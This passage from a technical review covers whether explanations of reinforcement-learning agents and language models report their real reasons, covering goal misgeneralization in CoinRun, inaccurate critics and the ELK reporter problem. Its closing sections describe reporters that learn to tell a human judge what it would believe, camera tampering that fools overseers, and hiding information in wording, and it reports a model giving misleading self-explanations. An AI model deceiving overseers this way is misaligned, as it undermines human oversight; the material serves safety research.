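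Step importance can still help an engineer decide where to look for a reason. Guo and colleagues studied a simulated runner that kept losing to an opponent that fell over on purpose instead of trying to block it. In lost games, EDGE gave the highest weights to the steps in which the opponent did this. Those steps had less weight in games the runner won. The researchers guessed that seeing the opponent disrupted the runner, so they hid the opponent from it at the highly weighted steps. The runner's win rate rose by 35.3 percentage points, compared with 8.5 to 25.4 when other methods chose the steps. This experiment is much closer to a test of reasons, because it changed what the agent observed instead of overriding its actions. But EDGE's weights identified only the steps, and the researchers had to watch the games to work out that the opponent was the cause.

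## Side models that explain in words

Credits and importance weights show an engineer where to look, but someone still has to work out the reason and put it into words. Several teams have trained a model to do this. The model takes in the situation, and usually the action, and writes a sentence such as "I moved left to avoid the truck". In most of these designs the agent would act the same way without the sentence, so what the sentence reveals depends on where the model learned its explanations.

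### Borrowing reasons from players

Early models of this kind learned from people. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, recorded 12 people thinking aloud while they played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river of logs. From 225 explained moves, the researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules that produces similar sentences for any position. A translation network then learned to turn a move and the board before and after it into such a sentence. In new positions, its sentence matched the correct rule 69 to 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always choosing the most common rule would have scored 17 to 20%.

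A rule counts as right here if it fits the game position, so a perfect score would mean that the network had learned to produce explanations like a player's, regardless of what made the frog move. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that rationalizations "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process". They wanted explanations that satisfy people, so they asked 53 people to rank three robots that behaved identically. One gave rationalizations, one only announced its moves and one displayed utility values. The robot that gave rationalizations was ranked first most often.

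In a larger study, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) paused the game for ten seconds after each move so that players could explain it. Sixty players explained more than 2,000 moves. The researchers trained one network that received only the 7-by-7 area around the frog and another that received the whole board. They then had 128 people rate the explanations for qualities such as how human they seemed and how well they justified the move. Both networks' explanations were rated above ones picked at random from the players' own, but below the best human ones.

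Another 65 people compared the two networks directly. The whole-board explanations gave 48 of them more confidence in the agent, while 15 preferred the narrow ones. One participant liked the whole-board network for giving "a much better picture of why it is making those decisions". Ehsan and colleagues had found that a simple Q-learning agent can play Frogger well with only a small window around the frog. The network most participants preferred could explain that agent's move by citing something the agent could not see, such as a log on the far side of the board. The moves in both studies came from human players, so there was no trained policy for the explanations to be right or wrong about.

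### Explaining as a training exercise

Written explanations can also help an agent learn. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, put an agent in a room with four objects and rewarded it for choosing the odd one out, such as the only green one. The objects varied in color, texture, position and either shape or size. In the respects that didn't matter, two objects shared each feature, so the agent had to compare all four.

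An explanation head received the same memory output as the policy and learned to produce sentences that the game generated from templates. When the agent stood next to an object, the sentence listed the object's properties. After the agent chose, the sentence explained why the choice was right or wrong, for example "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". Training on the head's error also updated the layers it shared with the policy, as in STRAT.

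In a harder version, each episode had four rounds and only one property counted throughout. In the first three rounds, the agent could use a magic wand to change an object's color, shape or texture and see which change earned a reward. It then had to choose an object by that property in the fourth round, which was worth ten times as much. The table shows how often the agents were correct at the end of training. Choosing among the four objects at random would be correct 25% of the time.

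| Task | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, 2D room | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| Odd one out, 3D room | 92.7% | 29.5% |
| Wand experiments, easy | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Wand experiments, hard | 90.5% | 24.6% |

Lampinen and colleagues tested several other extra training tasks, and none helped as much as explanations. All the agents in the main 2D comparison also learned to reconstruct the image on the screen. Reconstruction supplies far more information than a short sentence, but agents that had it without explanations reached only 61.9%. Agents with explanations and no reconstruction still did well. Practice at picking out an object by a named property, such as "red", made little difference.

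The content of the sentences mattered too. Random sentences that did not fit the room were useless. When the sentences fitted the room but ignored what the agent was doing, agents learned the basic task more slowly than with full explanations, and the sentences did not help at all in the wand experiments. Giving the agent the explanations as input, instead of making it predict them, did not help either. When only position and color, the easiest features to learn, could matter, agents learned just as quickly without explanations.

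All this is evidence that explaining changes what the policy learns, but not that the head's words describe the policy's choice, which Lampinen and colleagues did not test. They scored the object the agent chose and never compared the head's sentence with whatever had led to the choice. One of their measurements suggests that the two can differ. The head's errors fell sharply well before the agent mastered the task, so for a time the shared layers apparently held information that the head could use and the policy could not yet use well.

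Their experiment with overlapping clues comes closest to testing whether the explanations report the policy's reasons. During training, the correct object was unique in color, shape and texture, so the agent could succeed by using any of the three. Some agents learned to produce sentences that mentioned only one property. In the final tests, each property singled out a different object, so an agent's choice showed which property it was following.

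| Explanations during training | Property tested | Chose by that property |
|---|---|---|
| None | Color | 55.4% |
| None | Shape | 24.2% |
| None | Texture | 15.4% |
| Color only | Color | 95.5% |
| Shape only | Shape | 87.5% |
| Texture only | Texture | 86.2% |

All these agents received the same reward, so the sentences they learned determined which property they came to rely on. The agent that learned to mention shape, for example, usually did choose by shape. In the lamp rooms, a head that sends its gradient into the shared layers could likewise make a robot follow the lamp when it would otherwise have followed the door, and the explanation "going to the lamp" would then be true.

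Even so, a head that has learned to mention only shape cannot report anything else. The shape agents chose a different object in 12.5% of the tests, and the head would presumably have produced a sentence about shape in those cases too.

### Turning reward estimates into sentences

A sentence can also start from numbers learned alongside the agent. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train one "influence predictor" for each source of reward, such as a goal or a flight of stairs. The predictors learn from the agent's experience but do not affect its actions. Each one follows a version of the Q-learning rule:

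U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward from source c, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The absolute value makes penalties positive, so U_c measures a source's strength but not whether it is good or bad.

When a user asks why the robot went down instead of up, the system simulates the robot's route and the one the user suggested. It averages each predictor's output along each route and converts the differences into a sentence. If the stairs predictor's average is higher on the upper route, the sentence might include "I fear falling down the stairs".

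Because of the maximum in the formula, each predictor's output is calculated as if the agent will pursue that source alone, as each part does in the hybrid reward architecture. For a penalty, this means heading straight for it. If the robot could fall down the stairs two steps from now and lose 10 points, the stairs predictor outputs 8.1 (10 × 0.9²), even if the robot would never go near them. The number measures how close the danger is, not how much it affected the choice. A second robot that went down only because it always follows the left-hand wall would get the same sentence if it took the same route.

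Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested how well the predictors match the agent's choices. They added up the positive predictors for each action, subtracted the negative ones and picked the action with the highest result. This matched the agent's action 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in states where at least one predictor exceeded 0.1. A classifier trained on the predictors' outputs reached 76% overall. They call this agreement faithfulness, but the lamp head would also achieve it.

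The researchers also asked 81 people to predict an agent's route in a small grid with colored shapes, some of them dangerous. The first prediction was always wrong, because the researchers decided which shapes were dangerous only after each participant had answered. Participants then received either one of three kinds of explanation or only the correct answer, and made two more predictions.

| What participants saw | Both predictions right |
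|---|---|
| Sentence from the influence predictors | 85.7% |
| Average Q-value of each route | 66.7% |
| Heat map of the agent's values | 63.2% |
| Correct answer only | 55.0% |

With about 20 people in each group, only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant. The sentences also named the dangerous shape, while the Q-values and heat maps did not, and that advantage has little to do with the predictors. A card reading "blue squares are dangerous" might have worked just as well. The study is good evidence that people predict an agent better when they know what it loses points for, but it doesn't establish that the sentences gave the agent's reasons.

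### Explaining a decision the model has not seen

Large language models can write much more varied explanations than templates can. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, trained one to explain the decisions of a separate agent. The model sees the states, actions and rewards leading up to a decision, but not the decision itself, so its explanation cannot simply restate the decision and add a justification.

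The explainer earns a reward when a reader could work out the decision from its text. Three other language models act as the readers and rate how likely each possible decision is. Their ratings are noisy, so the researchers train a further network to reproduce them, using only cases in which the true decision got the highest rating. The reward for each sentence is the amount by which it raises this network's rating of the true decision.

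In battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, GPT-4o inferred the agent's action correctly from 76.4% of the explanations. The figure was 58.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on example explanations and 64.0% when the readers' raw ratings served as the reward. Some explanations stated the action outright, but masking those statements lowered accuracy only to 74.3%, so most of the information was in the reasoning.

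To earn this reward, the explainer must predict the agent's decision and give a convincing argument for it, but it doesn't have to identify how the agent reached that decision. In the lamp rooms, "the lamp is on the left, so the robot will turn left" would earn the full reward. The example explanations used to start its training came from another language model, o1-mini, which was given the correct decision but had no more information about the agent's internal workings than the Frogger players did.

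Yang and colleagues also tested 45 people, who inferred the right decision 89.2% of the time from the method's explanations, compared with 63.5% for the next-best method. The decisions were answers to multiple-choice maths problems. A clear worked solution leads a reader to the right answer however the original model found it, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method would explain a game agent.

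### Testing each claim on the agent

Kim and colleagues, whose Crafter benchmark compares policies with different goals, propose a method called FAX. Unlike the models above, it tests its explanation on the agent before showing it to the user. A language model first drafts an explanation using tools, including Shapley values and a summary of the episode. It then splits the draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones by changing the game state and running the policy, up to three times per claim.

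For example, a draft might claim that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted to collect iron. FAX can remove the iron from the scene and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. If it does, that is evidence against the claim, and FAX deletes or rewrites the claim. FAX leaves out claims it can't settle or marks them as uncertain.

The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with one policy, one game state and one question. Ten questions ask why the agent did something, 11 ask what it would do if something changed, ten ask when it would do something and ten ask about its plans. To evaluate an explanation, a language model makes predictions from it, and the score is the share that are correct.

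| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 |
| Output of the tools, without a language model | 0.20 |
| Draft written with tools | 0.17 |
| Draft revised after general reflection | 0.18 |
| Draft revised after testing its claims (FAX) | 0.46 |

The gain was largest for "why" questions, where the score rose from 0.13 for the untested draft to 0.54. The row for general reflection is an important control because FAX also gives the language model a second chance to write. When Kim and colleagues started from identical drafts, claim testing beat reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios, and reflection did not change the average score. Asking a language model to reconsider its explanation seems to add nothing unless the model can also check the agent.

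The researchers acknowledge that they lack another control, a version that runs the policy just as often but without targeting particular claims. It would show how much of the gain comes from seeing more of the agent's behavior. FAX also has an advantage because it edits game states and runs the policy, which is how the benchmark tests predictions. If the final explanation includes the result that the agent still makes the pickaxe without iron, the evaluator can reuse that result as one of its predictions. The Crafter score counts every prediction equally, although the researchers gave copied predictions like this less weight in a separate test on health, credit and reoffending data.

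These reservations affect the size of the gain more than its direction. A claim that holds up when tested by intervening on the policy is better supported than one that merely resembles what a player would say. But the checking raised FAX's use of tokens (pieces of text) to about 38,700 per question, compared with 14,900 for the untested draft.

### When the model explains itself

When a language model is the policy, the same network can make the decision and write the explanation. Its explanation might therefore include information unavailable to an outside model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation, in varying order.

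Five other models then predicted the first model's answer to a similar question that usually differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age. They made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The researchers repeated this for 7,000 pairs of questions and calculated the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

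For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The baseline matters because two similar patients often get the same answer, which a predictor can guess without reading an explanation.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. To test whether self-knowledge was responsible, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

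| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations improved predictions more than other models' explanations did, and the researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is small, since explanations from other models provided about 88 to 95% of the gain, probably because different models judge familiar cases in similar ways. A good prediction score can therefore come mostly from a plausible account of how any capable model would decide.

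Some explanations were misleading. For the ten models with published figures, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

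These were single decisions about short descriptions, not long sequences of actions in a game. The gain ranged from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

### Why a score of 0.46 does not mean 46% true

Kim and colleagues' score counts correct predictions, which someone has to derive from the explanation's statements. They point out that the score is "not the fraction of true statements in an explanation".

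A true explanation can score badly when it is judged by how well it predicts the agent's actions. Suppose an explanation correctly gives collecting wood as a Crafter agent's goal. The evaluator moves a tree to the agent's left and predicts a step left, but the agent steps up to get around a rock. A false explanation can also score well. If an agent is heading for the door, "going to the lamp" still predicts its moves whenever the tests leave the lamp beside the door.

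The score also depends on the evaluating model and the tests it uses. When Kim and colleagues used a smaller evaluating model, the score for FAX fell from 0.46 to 0.28, although FAX remained the best method. The original evaluator gave the same FAX explanations 0.40 on a second run because it came up with different tests, even though the share of true statements in the explanations could not have changed.

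Scores from different tasks are not comparable either. In the test on health, credit and reoffending data, the evaluator only had to predict whether a change would raise or lower a probability, so a random explanation would score about 0.5. In Crafter, the evaluator had to name the exact action, so FAX's 0.70 on the first test is not better than its 0.46 in Crafter. A language model with no access to the classifiers scored 0.74 on the first test, apparently from general knowledge. When the researchers retrained each classifier without its most important input, the language model's score dropped to 0.60 according to the paper's table, or 0.68 according to its text, while FAX scored 0.71.

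An agent that sometimes acts differently in the same situation also limits the score. Mayne and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B the same questions repeatedly and calculated that always predicting its most likely answer would achieve a gain of 77.8% rather than 100%. The measured gain of 35.6% was a little under half of that maximum.

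## When the situation differs from training

An explanation head can match a robot in a thousand training rooms and fail in the next one, as the lamp head does once someone moves the lamp. The robot and the head are the same as before, but the training rooms never included a case that would have made them match in a room like this.

### Same observations, different targets

A policy and a critic can learn from the same observations, but the policy has to pick good actions and the critic has to predict reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the features they need as related but not identical. If one output's errors dominate training, the shared layers may suit that output and work poorly for the other.

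In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with an imaginary assembly line, where an agent accepts good parts and rejects faulty ones. The agent only needs to know whether the current part is faulty to act perfectly, but a critic can't predict future reward perfectly without knowing how many parts are left. An agent given only the information the critic needs could not tell a good part from a faulty one.

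They found a similar split in agents trained with PPO on 16 video games. Compared with networks that shared layers, a separate critic held 35% more information about which level the agent was in, and a separate actor held 20% less. The separate networks still influenced each other, because the critic's estimates help train the actor. When the researchers gave the critic an extra learning task, the agent usually collected observations with more information relevant to that task. An explanation objective added to a critic could therefore change the policy even if the two share no layers.

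Different targets matter most when the training data fit several goals equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training on such data may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. It also proves that an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to imitate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every judgement during training was correct. Accurate labels therefore don't guarantee an accurate explanation head. The proofs show that these failures are possible but don't establish how often they occur.

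Training can also strengthen traits that merely correlate with reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a language model on maths problems for 20 steps, rewarding only correct answers. Internal features that had correlated with reward at the start generally became more active, mostly within the first five steps. The layers that produce these features were frozen, so the increase came from changes in the text the model wrote. An explanation head that read such a feature might name it as the model's aim, although the model was never rewarded for it.

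### The coin, the wall and the way right

The clearest evidence that two outputs can diverge in this way comes from CoinRun, the game in which an agent ran past the coin to the end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained the agent with PPO on 100,000 levels. The agent starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so getting the coin, reaching the wall and moving right all required the same moves.

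The researchers tested what the critic had learned to value by giving it 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that most affected the estimate highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin.

The researchers then made the end wall passable. If the actor had followed the critic's estimates, it would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it after passing through. But the agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. In a typical run, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

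Anyone who read the critic as an explanation would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall. The agent's behavior fits neither that goal nor the one it was rewarded for, which was reaching the coin. The actor and critic shared the layers that process the image, so reading the same layers as the policy doesn't ensure that an explanation head will keep matching it.

This evidence comes from one game, and the critic was an ordinary value estimate, not built to explain anything. A head with separate outputs for the coin, the wall and the direction of travel might have done better, although the training levels would not have taught it which one to report. Calling the wall the critic's goal is also a stretch. In the training levels, reward always followed soon after the agent reached the wall, so a high estimate there was a good forecast. "Moving right" is also an interpretation of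 the actor's behavior. The runs with a passable wall rule out that the actor was trying to stop at the wall, but other descriptions might fit the same runs.

### Levels that tell the goals apart

The obvious remedy is to train on some levels where the candidate goals require different moves. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent was far less likely to miss it and run to the end. Randomizing the coin's position in more levels helped further. The researchers measured only where the agent went, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the critic's values came to agree with the policy's actions.

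In a maze game, by contrast, an agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner continued to rely on location even when the cheese could appear anywhere in a small region around that corner. This changed only once the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how many separating levels an agent needs to learn the intended goal. With ordinary random sampling, the share needed was about 10% for agents that looked for cheese usually found in a corner and for agents that collected keys to open chests, and about 1% for agents that looked for cheese usually found on a dish. Agents need enough of these levels because an agent pursuing the wrong goal loses little reward when they are rare. If separating levels make up 1% of training and the agent earns nothing in them, it loses only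 about 1% of its possible reward. The researchers prove that such an agent can count as nearly optimal whenever the share of separating levels is no larger than the error that training tolerates.

Their alternative is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is out of place, so training gives it more of those levels. In the corner task, every regret-based method they tried worked with 1% separating levels. But the result depends on a good estimate of the best possible reward. In the keys task, one method estimated this from the agent's past scores and did worse than random sampling. The approach also needs a simulator that can produce separating levels and a reward that is correct in them.

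Varied training levels help only if the agent sometimes does the right thing in the unusual ones. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes language models playing games in which a key usually works but a hammer is occasionally the better choice. When training included enough successful switches to the hammer, reinforcement learning closed 74 to 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best policy. When the models rarely switched, training kept rewarding the key, and the small probability that the original model had given the hammer fell by a quarter to a half.

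An agent's earlier training can also shape what it does in new situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find objects of a given shape and color in mazes, in one or two stages. They then had the agents choose between objects in 276 different pairs. Nothing in training had determined most of these choices, yet the agents were fairly consistent. A model that gave each object a single score, fitted to some of the pairs, correctly predicted the object an agent would choose more often for 89.7% of the other pairs.

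Preferences learned in the first stage also persisted through a second stage with a different goal. A head that learned in the second stage to name the current target could therefore fail to report an older preference that still affected the agent's choices. Shape usually mattered more than color, but this doesn't always hold. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and it then chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young used one kind of network and trained each agent only once, so some of the patterns they found may be specific to that design.

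They also built a small model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Its predictions were accurate even for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. Such predictions could be used to check an explanation head, because they do not depend on the head or the policy's activations.

### Old data, changed worlds and untried actions

A head can also go wrong even if the agent's goal is clear, for example when the policy changes while the head is still learning from old data. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that PPO-style methods update the critic after every batch because the expected reward changes with the policy.

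Suppose half of a head's stored records come from an earlier policy, under which the robot went to the parcel in 80% of rooms, and half come from the current policy, under which it goes there in 10%. A head that learns from the recorded destinations will estimate a 45% chance of a trip to the parcel, which is wrong for both policies. A head is partly protected from this error if its updates use the action the agent would take now, as a belief map's do. Reweighting the old records can also help, but in FastSVERL's tests it did not fully match the accuracy of using new data.

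The world can also change while the policy stays the same. Suppose the warehouse floor is wet, and every step the robot attempts now fails half the time. Each step of progress then multiplies later rewards by about 0.82 instead of 0.9, because

0.5 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.82

The robot's estimates are still 5.9 for turning left and 4.4 for turning right, but the true values have fallen to 3.7 and 2.2. Left is still the better choice, so nobody watching the turn would notice that the estimates are out of date. The passable wall in CoinRun is a real case in which a rule change left the critic's estimate out of date.

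The third problem is that explanations that compare actions need values even for actions the agent seldom takes, and those values may be guesses. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how inaccurate such guesses can be. They trained pairs of deep Q-networks on identical data in the same order. The active network chose the actions that produced the data, and the passive network only learned from the data, much as a separate explanation model would.

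The two networks tended to give similar values to the actions the active network usually took, but less similar values to other actions. After 100 million steps, they gave the highest value to different actions in more than 75% of states, on average across 57 Atari games. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and its errors grew as training continued.

More training on the same data made the passive network play worse. In another experiment, the researchers copied a trained agent, including its weights, and kept training the copy on fresh play from the original. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. It collapsed more slowly when the copy trained on a fixed set of older play, which came from several versions of the policy and probably included more of the actions the latest version avoided. Fresh data alone therefore don't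 solve the problem, because a settled policy produces few examples of the actions it doesn't favor.

The passive network did better when the active one made more random moves. It also improved when 10 to 20% of its data came from its own play, and it matched the active network when half did. An explanation model that never acts can't correct its mistakes this way, although CrystalBox's replays of unusual actions serve a similar purpose.

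Sharing layers also helped. When the passive network used all but the last of the active network's layers, it played about as well as the active network. This suggests that a small head beside a policy is less likely than a separate model to misjudge rare actions, although the researchers measured how well the network played, not the accuracy of any explanation.

### How well critics track real returns

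A critic can help train a policy yet predict its returns poorly, even when the situation has not changed. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined value networks for simulated robots. On a two-legged walker, the network predicted its training targets well, even on data it had not seen. But those targets were partly built from its own earlier estimates, and its predictions differed from the returns the robot earned by about 50%. Even so, agents trained without a value network earned almost ten times less reward.

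Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, attribute part of the error to value networks settling on a mediocre solution that small adjustments can't improve. They searched among randomly altered copies of the network for a better one, and this improved both the value predictions and the agents' returns.

Recent tests on language models are more detailed, because researchers can stop an answer partway, let the model finish it many times and count how often it succeeds. *VinePPO* (2024) and *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) both used 256 continuations for each partial answer. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach to check whether critics detect when an answer gets better or worse. Each study also proposes a better way to estimate values.

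| Test | Ordinary PPO critic | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate within 0.05 of the true chance of success (*VinePPO*) | 65% at best | 70–90% |
| Successful attempt rated above a failed one, near the end (Liang and colleagues) | 78% | 94% |
| Correct direction of change between two points (Wang and colleagues) | 50.5% | 52.7% |

The last row is the most worrying for explanations because guessing would be right about half the time, and the ordinary critic's accuracy fell from 50.3% to 45.9% in a full training run. In one maths answer, a false claim cut the chance of success by 0.99, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.04. *VinePPO* similarly reports that, for most of training, the critic did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

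The training targets give these critics little information about which steps were wrong. The reward comes only at the end, so every step of a failed answer has the same target of 0, including the correct ones. The critic has to learn from many different answers which kinds of step lead to failure.

STRAT's explanations can say that a move brought the agent "closer" to its goal, and such explanations depend on these changes in value. The error rates from written mathematics may not carry over to STRAT's grid worlds, which are much simpler. But a critic that is roughly right about the level of future reward may still be wrong about which step raised it.

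Making a critic more accurate also doesn't make it better at reporting the policy's reasons. Liang and colleagues made their critic more accurate by giving it other attempts at the same problem, marked as right or wrong, which is information the policy never receives.

### When a wrong expectation is the right explanation

A good reply to many of these worries is that a head can be wrong about the world but right about what the agent expects, as with the locked door. On this view, the head should report the expectations the agent formed in training even when they are wrong, because they still drive its actions.

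This is correct for heads whose outputs are used to choose the action. On the wet floor, an agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value turns left because 5.9 is more than 4.4, whatever the true values are. The same is true of estimates for untried actions. Ostrovski and colleagues point out that even slightly overestimating the value of a rarely tried action can change an agent's behavior enough to ruin its performance. If the agent takes that action because its estimate is the highest, the mistaken estimate is the reason, and an explanation that displays it is faithful.

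The label may still mislead. A CoinRun agent might act on separate Q-values, one of them learned from coin rewards alone. That Q-value might stay high at the end wall even when there is no coin, and the agent would go there because of it. It would be faithful to report that the agent expects coin reward there, but people could easily misread a bar labelled "coin" as meaning that the agent has seen a coin.

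For heads trained beside the policy, the reply assumes without proof that the expectation the head reports also affects the policy. Establishing this requires an intervention. In CoinRun, the critic accurately displayed its outdated estimate of the wall, but that estimate was not directing the agent's actions, though it may have helped to train the agent's habits.

When a separate model produces the explanation, a wrong expectation may belong to that model rather than the agent. In the Atari experiments, the passive networks made errors that the active networks did not, despite learning from the same data. A user who saw only the passive network's values could not tell whether the active network made the same errors. A belief map stored in a table is a partial exception because it shares the agent's updates and therefore its mistakes, though it still has no effect on the action.

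## When the explanation itself is optimized

Old data and unfamiliar situations can make an explanation wrong by accident, but the way engineers train explanations can also make them systematically wrong. Training improves whatever its error or reward measures, but nobody can measure a policy's reasons directly. For the warehouse robot, engineers might instead optimize any of four things.

| What training optimizes | Example | What can go wrong |
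|---|---|---|
| The head's error, through shared layers | The error on "to reach the charger" adjusts layers that the policy uses | The robot's reasons change to fit the labels |
| A judge's approval | Staff rate each sentence | The head learns what staff would believe |
| A faithfulness score | A sentence earns reward if it passes a test | The head learns to pass that test and little else |
| The policy's own reward | The robot earns more when its sentence fits its turn | The robot changes its turn, or only its words |

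### When the head's error changes the policy

If a head's error reaches the shared layers, training minimises a sum:

total error = policy error + w × head error

Even a small weight w can matter when two rules earn the same reward, as following the door and following the lamp do in the lamp rooms. The policy error then doesn't push the agent toward either rule, so the head's labels can determine which one it learns, much as they did for the agents that learned to choose objects by shape.

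Language models that answer and explain with the same weights show similar side effects. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained two models to explain their own answers in three text-classification tasks. They computed the training error only on the explanations and some general data meant to prevent forgetting, yet the answers changed too. The larger model's accuracy at judging sentiment rose from 0.712 to between 0.773 and 0.795, depending on the type of explanation. Its accuracy at judging how two sentences relate fell from 0.814 to between 0.653 and 0.703.

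On news topics, two of the three explanation-trained versions kept their accuracy, but the third's fell from 0.815 to 0.597. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with that result. Ordinary forgetting may explain part of the decline.

Training the decision can also affect the explanation. *Why2Speak* tests a model that can decide either directly or after written reasoning. The model's score is macro-F1, which weights the two possible decisions equally and has a maximum of 1. Training only the direct decision raised the direct score from 0.096 to 0.620 but lowered the score after reasoning from 0.536 to 0.367.

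### The reporter problem

Having a judge rate explanations creates a different difficulty. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate it with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and a search picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. The video would still look good if the actions swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera.

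The network presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere to predict that video correctly. The researchers therefore add a second head, the *reporter*, which uses the computation it shares with the predictor to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People provide the training answers, but only for situations they fully understand.

Two different reporters would fit those answers. A *direct translator* finds what the network represents about the diamond and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

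| Is the diamond still there? | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after faking the video | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Training covers only situations like those in the first two rows. The reporters give identical answers there, so they have identical loss, and more data of the same kind will not separate them. Suppose people also mislabel 2 of 100 training cases because the video fooled them. The human simulator reproduces both mistakes and matches all 100 labels, while the direct translator matches only 98, so training favors the simulator.

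*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proved that an agent trained with flawless labels may imitate the judge instead of answering honestly. An honest answer is the one the agent considers most probable, whether or not it is true. The paper also showed that if the judge's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that earns the most reward possible in all situations must imitate the judge. These results apply to training that cannot distinguish between agents that perform equally well, so they might not apply to a method that also examines the network's internals.

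The vault questions concern plain facts about the world, which a person can check by walking up to a pedestal and looking. Christiano and colleagues deliberately avoid asking what the AI is "trying" to do, but explanation heads have to answer that question. Watching the warehouse robot arrive at the charger does not reveal whether it was heading there or following the left-hand wall, and staff would probably approve of "to reach the charger" in both cases. Even the easy cases may therefore lack reliable labels for the policy's reasons.

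### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues propose ways to favor the direct translator, then look for a case in which each one fails. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* applies the same test to the main ideas among 197 proposals submitted to its contest. The last two remedies below come from that contest.

| Remedy | Why it might favor the translator | How it could fail |
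|---|---|---|
| Have the person who planned the tampering label it | They know what an observer would miss | The reporter simulates a more careful observer |
| Use AI to improve people's understanding first | People can then label harder cases | The network may know things that people could learn only at far greater cost |
| Penalize complicated reporters | A translator needs no full model of human beliefs | Translating a very large network may be more complicated than simulating a person |
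| Penalize computation | A translator can reuse the network's own work | Simulating a person may be cheap in the training cases |
| Penalize reliance on the final video | A translator can read the diamond's position earlier | What people will believe may be settled before the theft |
| Penalize answers that don't fit together across situations | A simulator treats each situation separately | A reporter could learn to keep false answers consistent |
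| Reward answers that help a second AI | True answers contain useful information | The reporter can hide information in its wording or in answers nobody can check |
| Require similar answers for similar internal states | A simulator's answer flips once tampering becomes invisible | A small internal change, such as adding "not", can reverse the meaning |

The penalty for relying on the final video can fail when a thief rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter that answers as early as possible could therefore save effort by reporting what people will believe instead of what happens to the diamond.

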